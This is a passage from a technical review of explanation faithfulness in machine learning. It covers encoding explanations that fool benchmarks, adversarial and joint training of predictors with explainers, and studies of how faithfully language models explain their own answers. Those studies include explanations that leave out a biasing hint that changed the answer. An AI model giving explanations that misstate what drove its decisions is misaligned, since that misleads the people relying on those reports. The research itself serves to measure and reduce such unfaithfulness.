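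Deliberately misleading explanations can pass the test too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two ways to construct explanations for film reviews using nothing from the model except its predicted labels. These explanations lost less than the 10% cutoff for detection under EVAL-X at every length tested from 10 to 100. A black corner pixel is easy to catch because it doesn't predict the label by itself, but words such as "terrible" do predict a negative review, even when the model relied on something else.

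Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the problem into a formal definition. An explanation consists of a set of selected features, v, and their values, a. It is encoding if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability, the fact that v was selected gives further information about the label y to someone who already knows the values:

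$$y\not\perp E_v\;\big|\;x_v=a$$

Here E_v is 1 if the explainer selected exactly the set v and 0 otherwise. Knowing that the corner pixel is black leaves the odds at 50–50, but also knowing that the explainer selected it determines the answer.

In their main example, the features a, b and c are independent coin flips. The label equals a 90% of the time when c = 1, and equals b 90% of the time when c = 0. The explainer shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and never shows c. Someone who knows only that a = 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 70%, because a is relevant only half the time. But given that the explainer showed a, the true probability is 90%, because c must be 1.

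ROAR and FRESH, two older tests, check whether the label is still predictable from the features the explainer left out. In this example it isn't, so both tests give the encoding explainer their best possible score. EVAL-X does better, since Puli and colleagues proved that no explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score is encoding. But that score may be out of reach if the explanation has to be short. With a limit of one feature, the encoding explainer scores higher than a non-encoding one that always shows c. When shown a or b, the evaluator predicts that the label equals that feature's value and is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% when shown only c. No one-feature explanation scores higher than the encoding one. REAL-X optimises a similar score, so a tight limit on length could lead it to encode as well.

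Puli and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the dependence directly:

$$\text{ENCODE-METER}(e)=\mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\bigl[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v=a)\bigr]$$

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. It is zero exactly when the explanation is not encoding. It works out at about 0.10 nats for the coin-flip explainer and 0.69 for the corner pixels, the maximum for two equally common classes.

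A score of zero doesn't make an explanation useful, because an explainer that always shows the same irrelevant feature also gets zero. Puli and colleagues developed a further test, STRIPE-X, and proved that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. This standard is so strict that it places the explainer with the irrelevant feature above one that shows nearly all the evidence but encodes slightly. Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to a language model's explanations of sentiment and found encoding, even though the prompt included an instruction to avoid it.

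### Training against an adversary

Merlin-Arthur classifiers offer another remedy, based on proofs in which a verifier must reach the right answer from evidence chosen by someone it can't trust. A second, hostile selector tries to make the predictor give the wrong class, and the predictor may answer "don't know". The corner-pixel code fails against this selector, which can make the predictor answer "dog" by showing it the top-right pixel of a cat photograph.

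A short calculation shows what this can guarantee. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common. With the helpful selector, the predictor recognises at least a fraction 1 − ε_c of the cats. With the best possible hostile selector, it mistakes at most a fraction ε_s of the dogs for cats. If a dog photograph contains any evidence that would convince the predictor of "cat", the hostile selector can show it. So at most ε_s of the dog photographs contain such evidence, while at least 1 − ε_c of the cat photographs do. Therefore

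$$\Pr[\text{cat}\mid\text{convincing evidence is present}]\;\ge\;\frac{1-\varepsilon_c}{1-\varepsilon_c+\varepsilon_s}$$

If both error rates are 5%, the probability is at least 95%. Unlike the theorem about SASANet, this bound doesn't assume that training reached an optimum. But it depends on the error rate against the best possible hostile selector, and in practice researchers can only measure the error rate against the selector they trained. If that selector is weak, the measured error rate would be too low and the guarantee would look better than it is.

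The bound also applies to the convincing evidence as a whole, not to each piece of it. For example, there might be 100 pieces of evidence for "cat", where every cat photograph contains exactly one, spread evenly, and 1% of dog photographs contain all 100. The hostile selector would succeed on only 1% of dog photographs. But each piece would appear in 1% of cat photographs and 1% of dog photographs, so seeing it would not help a user tell whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog. Ruling this out requires a further assumption about how the pieces are distributed.

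### Converting a trained model, or explaining only some cases

Converting an existing network takes less computation than training one around its explanations. KMEx does this with prototypes, which are typical examples of each class. A simple conversion of this kind freezes the trained network, groups the training images by the features it computes for them, and replaces the output layer with a rule that assigns each new image to the class of the nearest group centre. The nearest prototype serves as the explanation and directly determines the prediction.

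Such a conversion can change predictions because the new rule draws different boundaries from the old output layer. With one prototype per class, both rules are linear in the internal features, but the new weights are determined by averages instead of being trained for accuracy. The explanation correctly identifies the nearest prototype, but the main difficulty remains because the distance depends on internal features that nobody can interpret. A reader can't tell, for example, whether a photograph was close to a prototype because of the dog or the grass.

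Partially interpretable models keep the black box for difficult cases. A decision list, a series of if-then rules checked in order, covers the rest. For a covered case, the explanation is the rule that applied and the fact that no earlier rule did, which together guarantee the prediction.

The loss of accuracy is easy to limit. If a bank's rules cover 60% of applications and their error rate there is one percentage point higher than the black box's, overall accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points. The bank can estimate both numbers from labelled cases not used to choose the rules. With 10,000 such cases, the measured coverage is within 1.4 percentage points of the true figure with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. The margin for the rules' accuracy is about 1.8 points, because only the roughly 6,000 covered cases can be used to measure it. The remaining 40% of applicants get a prediction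 with no explanation, and they probably include most of the difficult cases, since simple rules work best on easy ones.

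## Training prediction and explanation together

AutoGnothi freezes the predictor, while SASANet and similar models are designed around their explanations. Joint training lies between these approaches. It trains the same weights of an ordinary network on a prediction loss and an explanation loss at once. Published results differ on how this affects accuracy. In the AutoGnothi experiments, joint training reduced accuracy by 4.0%, while other researchers report almost no change or even a gain.

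### Why accuracy can move either way

Asking a model to explain itself restricts which models training can choose. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, studied such restrictions without having to define interpretability. They assumed only that training picks the best-fitting model from some smaller set that counts as interpretable. Standard learning theory then splits the change in error on new data into two parts:

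$$(R^{\star}_{I}-R^{\star})+(\varepsilon_{I}-\varepsilon)$$

Here R* is the lowest error of any model in the full set, and R*_I is the lowest error in the interpretable set. The trained models have extra errors, ε and ε_I, above these minimums because they learn from limited data. R*_I can't be lower than R*, because every interpretable model is also in the full set. But ε_I is often lower than ε, because a smaller set has fewer models that can fit noise in the data.

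Suppose we fit a linear model by least squares, with noise variance 1 and independent features that each have variance 1. Estimating one more coefficient from n examples adds about 1/n to the expected squared error on new cases. Leaving out a feature whose true coefficient is 0.05 adds 0.05², or 0.0025. The simpler model therefore predicts better with 100 examples, where estimating the coefficient would add about 0.01, but worse with 1,000, where it would add only about 0.001.

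According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), choosing an interpretable model means losing accuracy when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The size of this loss seems to vary. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, where random forests beat the main transparent model by less than 5% in accuracy on average, and a study of policy data that found no direct trade-off.

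A large network usually has many settings of its weights that predict about equally well. Some of them may also give good explanations, but joint training still has to find one.

### When two losses conflict

Suppose a network has a single weight w, with prediction loss w² and explanation loss (w − 1)². Prediction is best at w = 0 and explanation at w = 1. Minimising the sum of the losses gives w = 0.5, where each loss is 0.25. If each task has its own weight, training moves the prediction weight to 0 and the explanation weight to 1, and both losses are zero.

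We can favour prediction by multiplying its loss by α and the explanation loss by 1 − α. Training then settles at w = 1 − α, with a prediction loss of (1 − α)² and an explanation loss of α². At α = 0.8, the prediction loss is 0.04 and the explanation loss is 0.64.

A loss's gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. At w = 0.3, the prediction gradient is 0.6 and the explanation gradient is −1.4, so any small step that reduces one loss raises the other. In a network with many weights, a small step of size η against the explanation gradient g_e changes the prediction loss by about

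$$-\eta\;g_p\cdot g_e$$

where g_p is the prediction gradient. The gradients conflict when g_p · g_e is negative, because the step then makes predictions worse.

The prediction and explanation losses can conflict during training and still both reach their minimums by the end. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, with a prediction loss of u² and an explanation loss of (u + v)². At u = 1 and v = −2, the gradients are (2, 0) and (−2, −2). Their dot product is −4, so they conflict, but both losses are zero at u = v = 0.

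Conversely, if joint training settles at a point that is not ideal for both tasks, the gradients there must conflict. The combined loss stops falling only where the two gradients cancel, so they are either both zero or exactly opposed. A conflict therefore doesn't show whether a better solution exists.

### Froyo and Duo

*Gnothi Seauton* compares AutoGnothi with two other designs, Froyo and Duo, for ViT-base on ImageNette. Both keep the usual encoder and prediction head and add an explanation head. Froyo trains only the explanation head, while Duo trains everything. The table's scores for Froyo and Duo are AutoGnothi's results minus the reported differences.

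| Design | Accuracy | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGnothi | 99.44% | 0.987 | 0.795 |
| Froyo | 99.44% | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Duo | about 95.4% | 0.946 | 0.937 |
| Random order of patches | – | 0.958 | 0.958 |

Duo makes about eight times as many errors as the original classifier. Its developers blame conflicting gradients, which they observed during training. They describe training one model to balance accuracy and explanation quality as "difficult, if not impossible".

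Froyo's results cast doubt on this. Froyo and Duo have the same architecture, so Duo's possible settings include the one that Froyo ended with, which has the original accuracy and slightly better explanation scores than Duo. In the one-weight example, every improvement in one loss costs something in the other. Duo gave up accuracy and got nothing for it, so its training probably failed to find a good solution that was available. (The comparison isn't exact, because training doesn't minimise the insertion and deletion scores directly.)

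Both designs also seem to have barely learned to explain. Their insertion scores are lower than those of a random order, and their deletion scores are only about 0.02 better. The random-order scores may not be strictly comparable, since Froyo and Duo could have used different surrogates. Freezing the encoder is unlikely to be Froyo's only problem, because Covert and colleagues' explainer performed almost as well with its backbone frozen.

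The training settings might explain some of this. The appendix gives a batch size of 32 for training classifiers but only 2 for training explainers. If Duo used the smaller batches, each estimate of its classification gradient came from two photographs. The paper also doesn't say how Duo's two losses were weighted, and the explanation loss may have outweighed the classification loss. Varying the batch size and the loss weight would show whether the 4.0% drop is typical of joint training.

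AutoGnothi's developers suggest that it does better because prediction and explanation use related features. As evidence, they report that its explainer's features are more similar to the original model's than those of other explainers. But AutoGnothi keeps the original model's backbone, so we would expect the features to be similar. Froyo also leaves its encoder unchanged, yet its explanations are poor.

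### Whether it is still the same model

The developers' other objection to Duo, the ship of Theseus argument, is that after retraining, nobody can be sure the explanations are about the original model. Whether this matters depends on which model someone needs to explain. If a bank's classifier rejected an applicant last year, an explanation from a retrained version is weak evidence about that decision. But if the bank replaces the old classifier with the retrained one, explanations of new decisions only have to describe the new classifier.

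The bank can also run both versions on the same inputs to measure how much the predictions have changed. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, they disagree on between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂ of the inputs. Duo must therefore disagree with the original classifier on between 4.0% and 5.1% of the test images.

AutoGnothi doesn't entirely escape the objection, because its explanations describe a surrogate and not the predictor itself.

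### One For All

In *One For All*, Naouar, Vogt and colleagues (2025) trained medical image classifiers to predict and explain together. For each patch and class, their network outputs one number, φ⁺, for when the patch is visible and another, φ⁻, for when it is hidden. The patch's attribution for that class is φ⁺ − φ⁻. The network makes its prediction by adding up the attributions for each class and converting the totals to probabilities.

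Training minimises the sum of three losses:

- The classification loss compares the prediction for the whole image with the true label.
- The masking loss hides a random set of patches and compares the new prediction with the true label.
- The self-explanation loss hides patches in 32 different ways. For each one, it compares the network's output on the masked image with an estimate from the whole image.

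The estimate for a set S of visible patches is

$$u(S)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i^{+}+\sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i^{-}\Bigr)$$

where σ converts class scores to probabilities. The output on the masked image comes from the same formula, but with values of φ⁺ and φ⁻ that the network computes from the masked image.

Naouar and colleagues also trained the same architecture with only the classification loss, so their comparison is better controlled than Duo's. The last column of the table gives the change in AUC, on a scale from 0 to 100.

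| Dataset | Classification loss only | All three losses | Change in accuracy | Change in AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colon tissue | 96.6% | 97.0% | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Skin lesions | 90.4% | 91.6% | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Retinal scans (OCT) | 92.8% | 92.7% | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 91.7% | 91.3% | −0.4 | +3.7 |
| Retinal photographs | 66.3% | 68.3% | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| Breast ultrasound | 91.0% | 88.5% | −2.5 | +1.3 |
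| Blood cells | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Abdominal CT, coronal | 85.7% | 84.7% | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Abdominal CT, sagittal | 83.8% | 83.2% | −0.6 | +0.2 |

Average accuracy was 88.6% without the extra losses and 88.5% with them. The published table has no error bars, and some of the test sets are small. The largest drop, on the standard breast ultrasound test set, amounts to four of 156 images. If we treat the nine changes in accuracy as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from a loss of about 1.1 points to a gain of about 0.9. An average loss of one point is therefore possible, but a loss as large as Duo's is unlikely.

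The evidence about the explanations is weaker. When Naouar and colleagues added and removed patches in order of importance, their attributions scored better than simple gradients and attention weights on all nine datasets. They did not compare their method with ViT Shapley or measure how close their attributions were to exact Shapley values.

### Shapley estimation as a training task

Fan, Yang and Ma (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, applied joint training to classifiers already trained on ImageNet. Their network outputs a score for every patch and class, and the sum over patches is the class score. The patch scores are also the attributions. The training loss is

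$$\ell=\ell_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y,S}\Bigl[\Bigl(f_y(x_S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_{i,y}(x)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where ℓ_cls is the usual classification loss and λ sets the weight of the explanation loss. f_y(x_S) is the network's score for class y when it sees only the patches in S, and φ_i,y(x) is the attribution it gave to patch i when it saw the whole image. The sets S come from the Shapley kernel, as in AutoGnothi.

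This method doesn't need a surrogate, because the network itself learns to handle partly hidden images. Fan and colleagues object that ViT Shapley's explainer interprets its surrogate rather than the model people want to explain. The joint method also doesn't need a correction step. Its score is zero when no patches are visible, so the attributions always sum to the difference that the efficiency axiom requires.

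Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.0% to 76.8% for ViT-base and from 75.3% to 76.3% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With 50,000 validation images, gains of this size are unlikely to come from the choice of test images. But the gains can't all be credited to the explanation loss, because the baselines are the original pretrained models and Fan and colleagues trained theirs further. They also changed how the networks combine information from the patches, and the new ResNet-50 uses about 60% more computation because it works on a finer grid.

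They also applied the method to a version of CLIP and tested how well the model matched images with captions. Of eight retrieval scores, five rose and three fell, and none changed by more than 0.4 percentage points.

On tests that hide the most important parts of an image, the new models' explanations scored better than those of every other method tested. For example, the average drop in confidence was 0.803 for the new ViT-base and 0.676 for ViT Shapley. However, each self-explaining method was tested on its own network, while ViT Shapley was tested on the ordinary ViT-base. A network that easily loses confidence when parts of an image are hidden can score well even if its explanations are no better.

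### How an explanation loss can cost nothing

When the predictor is frozen, only the attributions can change to reduce the explanation loss. In joint training, the predictor can also change to become easier to explain. In the earlier dog photograph example, even the exact Shapley values leave a loss of 0.0025, because revealing the left half alone adds 0.2 and revealing the right half alone adds 0.1, but revealing both adds 0.4.

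Joint training could remove this loss by lowering the output for the whole photograph from 0.9 to 0.8. The attributions would then be 0.2 and 0.1, which match the effect of each half exactly, but the model would be less confident in the right answer. Training could instead raise the output for the left half from 0.7 to 0.75 and for the right half from 0.6 to 0.65. Attributions of 0.25 and 0.15 would then match exactly, and the output for the whole photograph would stay at 0.9.

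The classification loss in Fan and colleagues' method covers only whole images, so their network can adjust its outputs on partial images in this way. This could help explain why accuracy didn't fall. AutoGnothi has less freedom to do this because its surrogate has to imitate a fixed classifier. The masking loss in *One For All* also restricts the outputs on partial images by requiring them to match the true labels.

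### How much weight the explanation needs

Yoshikawa and colleagues tested different weights for the two losses when they trained CLIP classifiers on ten datasets. In one version, classification and explanation had separate output heads, and training changed both heads and the encoder. The table shows the average results. The last column compares the ranking of the patches with KernelSHAP's.

| Weight on classification | Weight on explanation | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
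| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 | 91.0% | −0.146 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90.2% | 0.214 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 90.1% | 0.211 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 89.6% | 0.210 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 88.6% | 0.211 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 47.4% | 0.218 |

A weight of 0.1 on explanation produced almost all of the improvement in the explanations and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Larger weights lowered accuracy further without making the explanations noticeably better. This result is much more favourable than the one-weight example, where every change in α reduces one loss and increases the other.

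Training on explanations alone gave an average accuracy of 47.4%, almost the same as CLIP's 47.5% before any training on these datasets. The explanation loss therefore seems to have had little effect on average accuracy, although accuracy varied more between datasets afterwards.

In the main design, classification and explanation shared one fixed output head. Average accuracy was 90.9% with a weight of 0.2 on the explanation loss, compared with 89.0% when the same design was trained only to classify. In the same experiments, adding an explanation loss lowered accuracy when the heads were trainable.

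Yoshikawa and colleagues also measured how much each of the encoder's attention heads (units that combine information from different patches) matters to each task. In the first six of twelve layers, the correlation between a head's importance for classification and its importance for explanation was at least 0.90. In the last layer, it was 0.43. The two tasks share most of their early processing, but this doesn't show that training for each task would change that processing in the same way. The measure ignores direction, so a head could count as important to both tasks even if their losses pushed it in opposite directions.

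These models learned to reproduce attributions that KernelSHAP had computed for separate classifiers, which were trained only to classify. The explanation loss therefore rewards a jointly trained model for describing another model's behaviour, the reverse of the Theseus problem.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Without explanation loss | With explanation loss | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
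| Duo | 99.4% | about 95.4% | Original classifier |
| *One For All* | 88.6% | 88.5% | Same architecture |
| Fan and colleagues, ViT-base | 75.0% | 76.8% | Pretrained model without further training |
| Fan and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 76.3% | Pretrained model without further training |
| Yoshikawa and colleagues, fixed head | 89.0% | 90.9% | Same architecture |
| Yoshikawa and colleagues, trainable heads | 91.0% | 90.1% | Same architecture |

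Part of the difference may come from how accurate the models already were. Duo started from a classifier that was wrong on only 0.56% of images, so extra training could hardly improve it and could easily make it worse. The ImageNet models were wrong on about a quarter of images, and training them on partly hidden images may have reduced overfitting, as other ways of altering training images often do.

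The designs also differ in how they link prediction and explanation. In *One For All* and in Fan and colleagues' method, the prediction is the sum of the attributions, so the classification loss trains the attributions too. Duo has a separate explanation head that isn't used to make the prediction. But this difference can't fully explain the results, because Yoshikawa and colleagues' models with separate heads lost only about one point at each weight that favoured classification.

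None of these experiments starts from Duo and changes one factor at a time. The evidence shows that joint training can avoid losing several points of accuracy, but not that it avoids any loss, particularly for classifiers that are already close to perfect.

### What remains true after training

Some properties follow from a model's structure, although a low training loss is not itself a guarantee. In Fan and colleagues' model, for example, the attributions always add up to the class score. The loss also meets the conditions of AutoGnothi's Theorem 2 because it is an average of squares, the masks come from the Shapley kernel, and the attributions have the right total. The average squared distance from the exact Shapley values is therefore 2H_{d−1} times the excess loss. These values belong to the predictor itself, so there is no further gap between predictor and surrogate.

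Measuring this loss on new images would again give an upper limit on the average error, but the limit would be useful only if the loss were very low. In the earlier example, where 20 of the 196 patches share all the credit, keeping the error below a tenth of the attributions' norm would require a typical mismatch of no more than about 0.65% of the output. The training loss also averages over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it could be low even if the attributions for the predicted class were poor. A user would need to measure the loss for that class separately.

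Even exact Shapley values could be uninformative here. Suppose the network recognises a dog from whatever patches are visible, and gives each visible patch 1/196 of the full class score. With half the patches hidden, the output is half the score, and the whole-image attributions for the visible patches also add up to half. If any ten patches are enough to recognise the dog and fewer reveal nothing, the average explanation loss is about 0.0001 times the squared class score. The attributions are almost exactly right for this network, but they are the same for background patches as for patches showing the dog.

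Fan and colleagues' trained networks didn't learn the uninformative solution. When the researchers turned the attributions into outlines of the main object, 83.8% of pixels were correct for ViT-base and 85.8% for ResNet-50. Starting from pretrained features probably helped, but the explanation loss doesn't rule out the uninformative solution.

*One For All* has a weaker guarantee. Its prediction is also a sum of attributions, but its explanation loss uses a KL divergence and a different distribution of masks, so the equality behind Theorem 2 doesn't apply. The published formulas are also mismatched when every patch is visible, because the estimate u(S) sums only the φ⁺ values, while the prediction sums φ⁺ − φ⁻. The two agree only if the φ⁻ values have the same total for every class.

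### Training for sufficient reasons

Sufficient-subset training teaches a network to output a set of features that is enough to determine its prediction. The network reads the whole input and outputs a label and a selection S. It then reads the input again with the unselected features hidden or replaced. A typical loss is

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{suff}}+\xi\,|S|$$

where ℓ_suff is large if the prediction changes on the second reading, and ξ is the penalty for each selected feature. Without this penalty, the network could always select the whole input.

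The choice of replacement values determines what "sufficient" means. With grey pixels, the selected pixels only have to preserve the prediction against a grey background. Random values from other images make the test harder, and values chosen to change the prediction bring it closest to the strict definition of a sufficient reason. Fixed replacements also make it easier for the network to encode the prediction in its choice of features, as L2X did.

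The loss in accuracy depends on the task. In the earlier example, the label is 1 when two features are both present or both absent, so every sufficient reason contains both. If all four combinations are equally common and the length penalty is strong enough to limit the network to one feature, the network can do no better than guessing, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The same penalty doesn't reduce accuracy when the label depends on only one feature.

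Training doesn't guarantee that the selected features are sufficient for a new input, but a user can test them. If 300 random replacements of the other features all leave the prediction unchanged, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of such replacements would change it. For a small network, a verifier could try to prove that no replacement changes the prediction. The search described earlier takes one proof attempt per feature, but here the network has already selected a set, so one attempt could be enough to prove it sufficient. The set might still contain unnecessary features.

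## Language models that explain themselves in words

A language model can explain an answer in ordinary sentences. For example, it might say that a patient probably has heart disease and cite the patient's age and chest pain. The same weights produce both the answer and the explanation. Researchers have measured how faithful such explanations are and trained models to improve them, but none of the studies discussed here proves a limit on how wrong an explanation can be.

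### Why the convergence proofs do not carry over

AutoGnothi's Theorem 2 measures error against a fixed target, the exact Shapley values. Explanations in words have no such agreed target. "The patient is over 60" and "her age raises the risk" might both be right, and there is no standard way to measure how far either is from the truth. If we trained a model on example explanations, a proof that training converges would show only that the model had learned to reproduce the examples, which might be wrong about how it makes decisions.

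Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation depends on the decisions of one particular model, so nobody can write the correct explanations once and reuse them for other models or later training steps. AutoGnothi avoids the problem of changes during training by freezing the predictor. When a model uses the same weights to answer and explain, a training step that improves its explanation of an answer can also change the answer.

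A second obstacle is that the Shapley formula needs a fixed set of features, which text doesn't have. In a medical report, the features could be words, sentences or facts, and the model might also rely on medical knowledge that isn't in the report.

A third obstacle is the order in which the model gives its answer and its explanation. If the answer comes first, nothing forces the explanation to give the reasons that produced it. The model can make a plausible case for the answer just from reading it and the question, as an outsider could. If the explanation comes first, the answer can depend on it, but the explanation can still omit something that influenced both. For example, a hint in the question might lead a model to argue for option A and then choose it, without mentioning the hint.

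### How much explanations help an observer

Mayne and colleagues ran their prediction test on 18 language models, using 7,000 pairs of similar questions from seven datasets. Six of the datasets contain records about people, such as patients or employees, and the seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over five predictors (the models that guess the answers). NSG is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed, and the last column is each model's own accuracy on the six datasets with known answers.

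| Model | Predictor's accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG | Model's own accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 67% |

The last three were among the strongest models available at the time of the study, though newer ones have since replaced them. Gemma 3 4B had the highest NSG of all 18 models even though it was right only about half the time, so a model can explain poor decisions relatively well. Mayne and colleagues didn't train any model to be more faithful, so their results don't show how such training would affect accuracy. They did test successive versions of Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. Its NSG rose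 during the later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, and reached 34.3% for the final 32-billion-weight version.

Most of the benefit doesn't seem to require special knowledge of the model being explained. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the five families (from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5). About nine-tenths of the gain therefore came from reasons that another capable model would also have given. The drop was statistically significant in every family, so models seem to have some extra information about themselves.

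The score also depends on the predictor. Without explanations, predictors overestimated how often the answer would change. For example, gpt-oss-20b predicted a different answer in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 18%. Part of the gain therefore comes from correcting this bias. The published accuracies imply an NSG of about 23% for the two strongest predictors, compared with 33% to 36% for the other three.

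The average NSG also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

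Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The count appears to include cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation.

Even a perfect explanation might not reach an NSG of 100%, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen 3 32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%. Its explanations scored 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

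### Training on constructed explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two versions of Tulu 2, with 7 and 13 billion weights, on explanations that a program had constructed. The models classified the sentiment of tweets, the topic of news headlines, and whether one sentence implies another (a dataset called SNLI). For each input, the program hid one word at a time and found the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. It then used this word to write an explanation in one of three styles:

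- An attribution names the word.
- A redaction repeats the text with the word blanked out.
- A counterfactual replaces the word with one that should change the answer.

If the model labels "I hate waking up early" negative, for example, the three explanations might be "hate", the same sentence with "hate" blanked out, and "I love waking up early". Doi and colleagues trained each model on 50,000 constructed explanations, mixed with 10,000 of its original training examples to limit forgetting. They counted an explanation as faithful if making the corresponding edit changed the model's answer. The table shows the results for the larger model.

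| Style | Task | Faithful before | Faithful after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution | Tweets | 14.0% | 25.5% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| Attribution | SNLI | 17.7% | 29.9% | 81.4% | 65.3% |
| Attribution | Headlines | 18.5% | 28.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |
| Redaction | Tweets | 11.0% | 20.4% | 71.2% | 77.3% |
| Redaction | SNLI | 31.7% | 30.6% | 81.4% | 70.3% |
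| Redaction | Headlines | 14.9% | 26.5% | 81.5% | 80.7% |
| Counterfactual | Tweets | 30.3% | 59.5% | 71.2% | 79.5% |
| Counterfactual | SNLI | 24.3% | 19.2% | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Counterfactual | Headlines | 4.9% | 41.7% | 81.5% | 81.8% |

Faithfulness improved in 15 of 18 comparisons across both models. Training instead on the correct labels raised accuracy to about 90% but improved faithfulness only slightly, so most of the gain in faithfulness came from the explanations.

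Average accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points across Doi and colleagues' 18 comparisons. It fell in all six SNLI comparisons, and attribution training lowered headline accuracy by 21.8 points in both models. Doi and colleagues say that accuracy did not drop significantly, but with about 5,000 test examples per task, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about two points. The training loss on the constructed examples covered only the explanations, so those examples did not directly reward the model for keeping its classifications accurate.

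The loss of accuracy also makes the faithfulness scores harder to interpret. If training made the classifier less stable, more edits would change its answers, no matter which words the explanations named. Blanking out random words before and after training would show how much of the improvement came from that instability, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

The test can also penalise a correct explanation. If a tweet contains both "love" and "wonderful", blanking out either word might leave the answer positive, just as an applicant at the OR bank could lose the guarantor and still get the loan. The constructed explanations named the most influential word by design, yet blanking out that word changed the smaller model's answer for only 34.2% of a sample of tweets. After attribution training, the model's own explanations passed the test for 30.0% of the test tweets, close to the rate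 for the constructed explanations it was trained to match.

Training in one style also improved explanations in the others, but some of the samples were small because Doi and colleagues excluded explanations that broke the instructions. The test of attributions after counterfactual training used 4,793 tweets, while the test of redactions after attribution training used only 175 of 5,000. Only 30 headlines remained for the test of counterfactuals after redaction training. Only the improvements in attributions carried over reliably to new tasks. For example, training on tweets raised the larger model's faithfulness by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on headlines.

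### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B without writing any explanations for them to copy. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The questions were about everyday social situations and whether one sentence implies another.

The researchers inserted something into each question and checked whether the model's answer changed. The insertion was either a random word, such as "secretly", or a biasing remark, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The model then had to explain its answer to the altered question. The reward was

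$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M=I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where I is 1 if the insertion changed the answer, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. Always mentioning it would earn the reward only half the time, because the researchers chose equal numbers of insertions that did and didn't change the answer.

The table gives the correlation between I and M, which is 0 if the mentions are unrelated to the influence and 1 if they match perfectly. The new datasets contain kinds of questions that were not in the models' training data.

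| Model and insertion | Test questions, before | After | New datasets, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, biasing remarks | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, biasing remarks | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

Cheah and colleagues' figures support their claim of consistent transfer to new datasets only for biasing remarks. For random words, the correlation remained close to zero. They also report that after training on random words, Llama learned to mention biasing remarks, with a correlation of 0.178. But their results table lists that figure for a model trained on biasing remarks and tested on random words. For the transfer they describe, the table gives 0.057, compared with 0.038 before training.

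These are large improvements, but they don't guarantee that any particular explanation is right. When half the insertions change the answer, a correlation of φ between mentions and influence means that the two match in at most (1 + φ)/2 of cases. For φ = 0.664, the limit is 83%, so at least one explanation in six either omits an insertion that changed the answer or mentions one that didn't.

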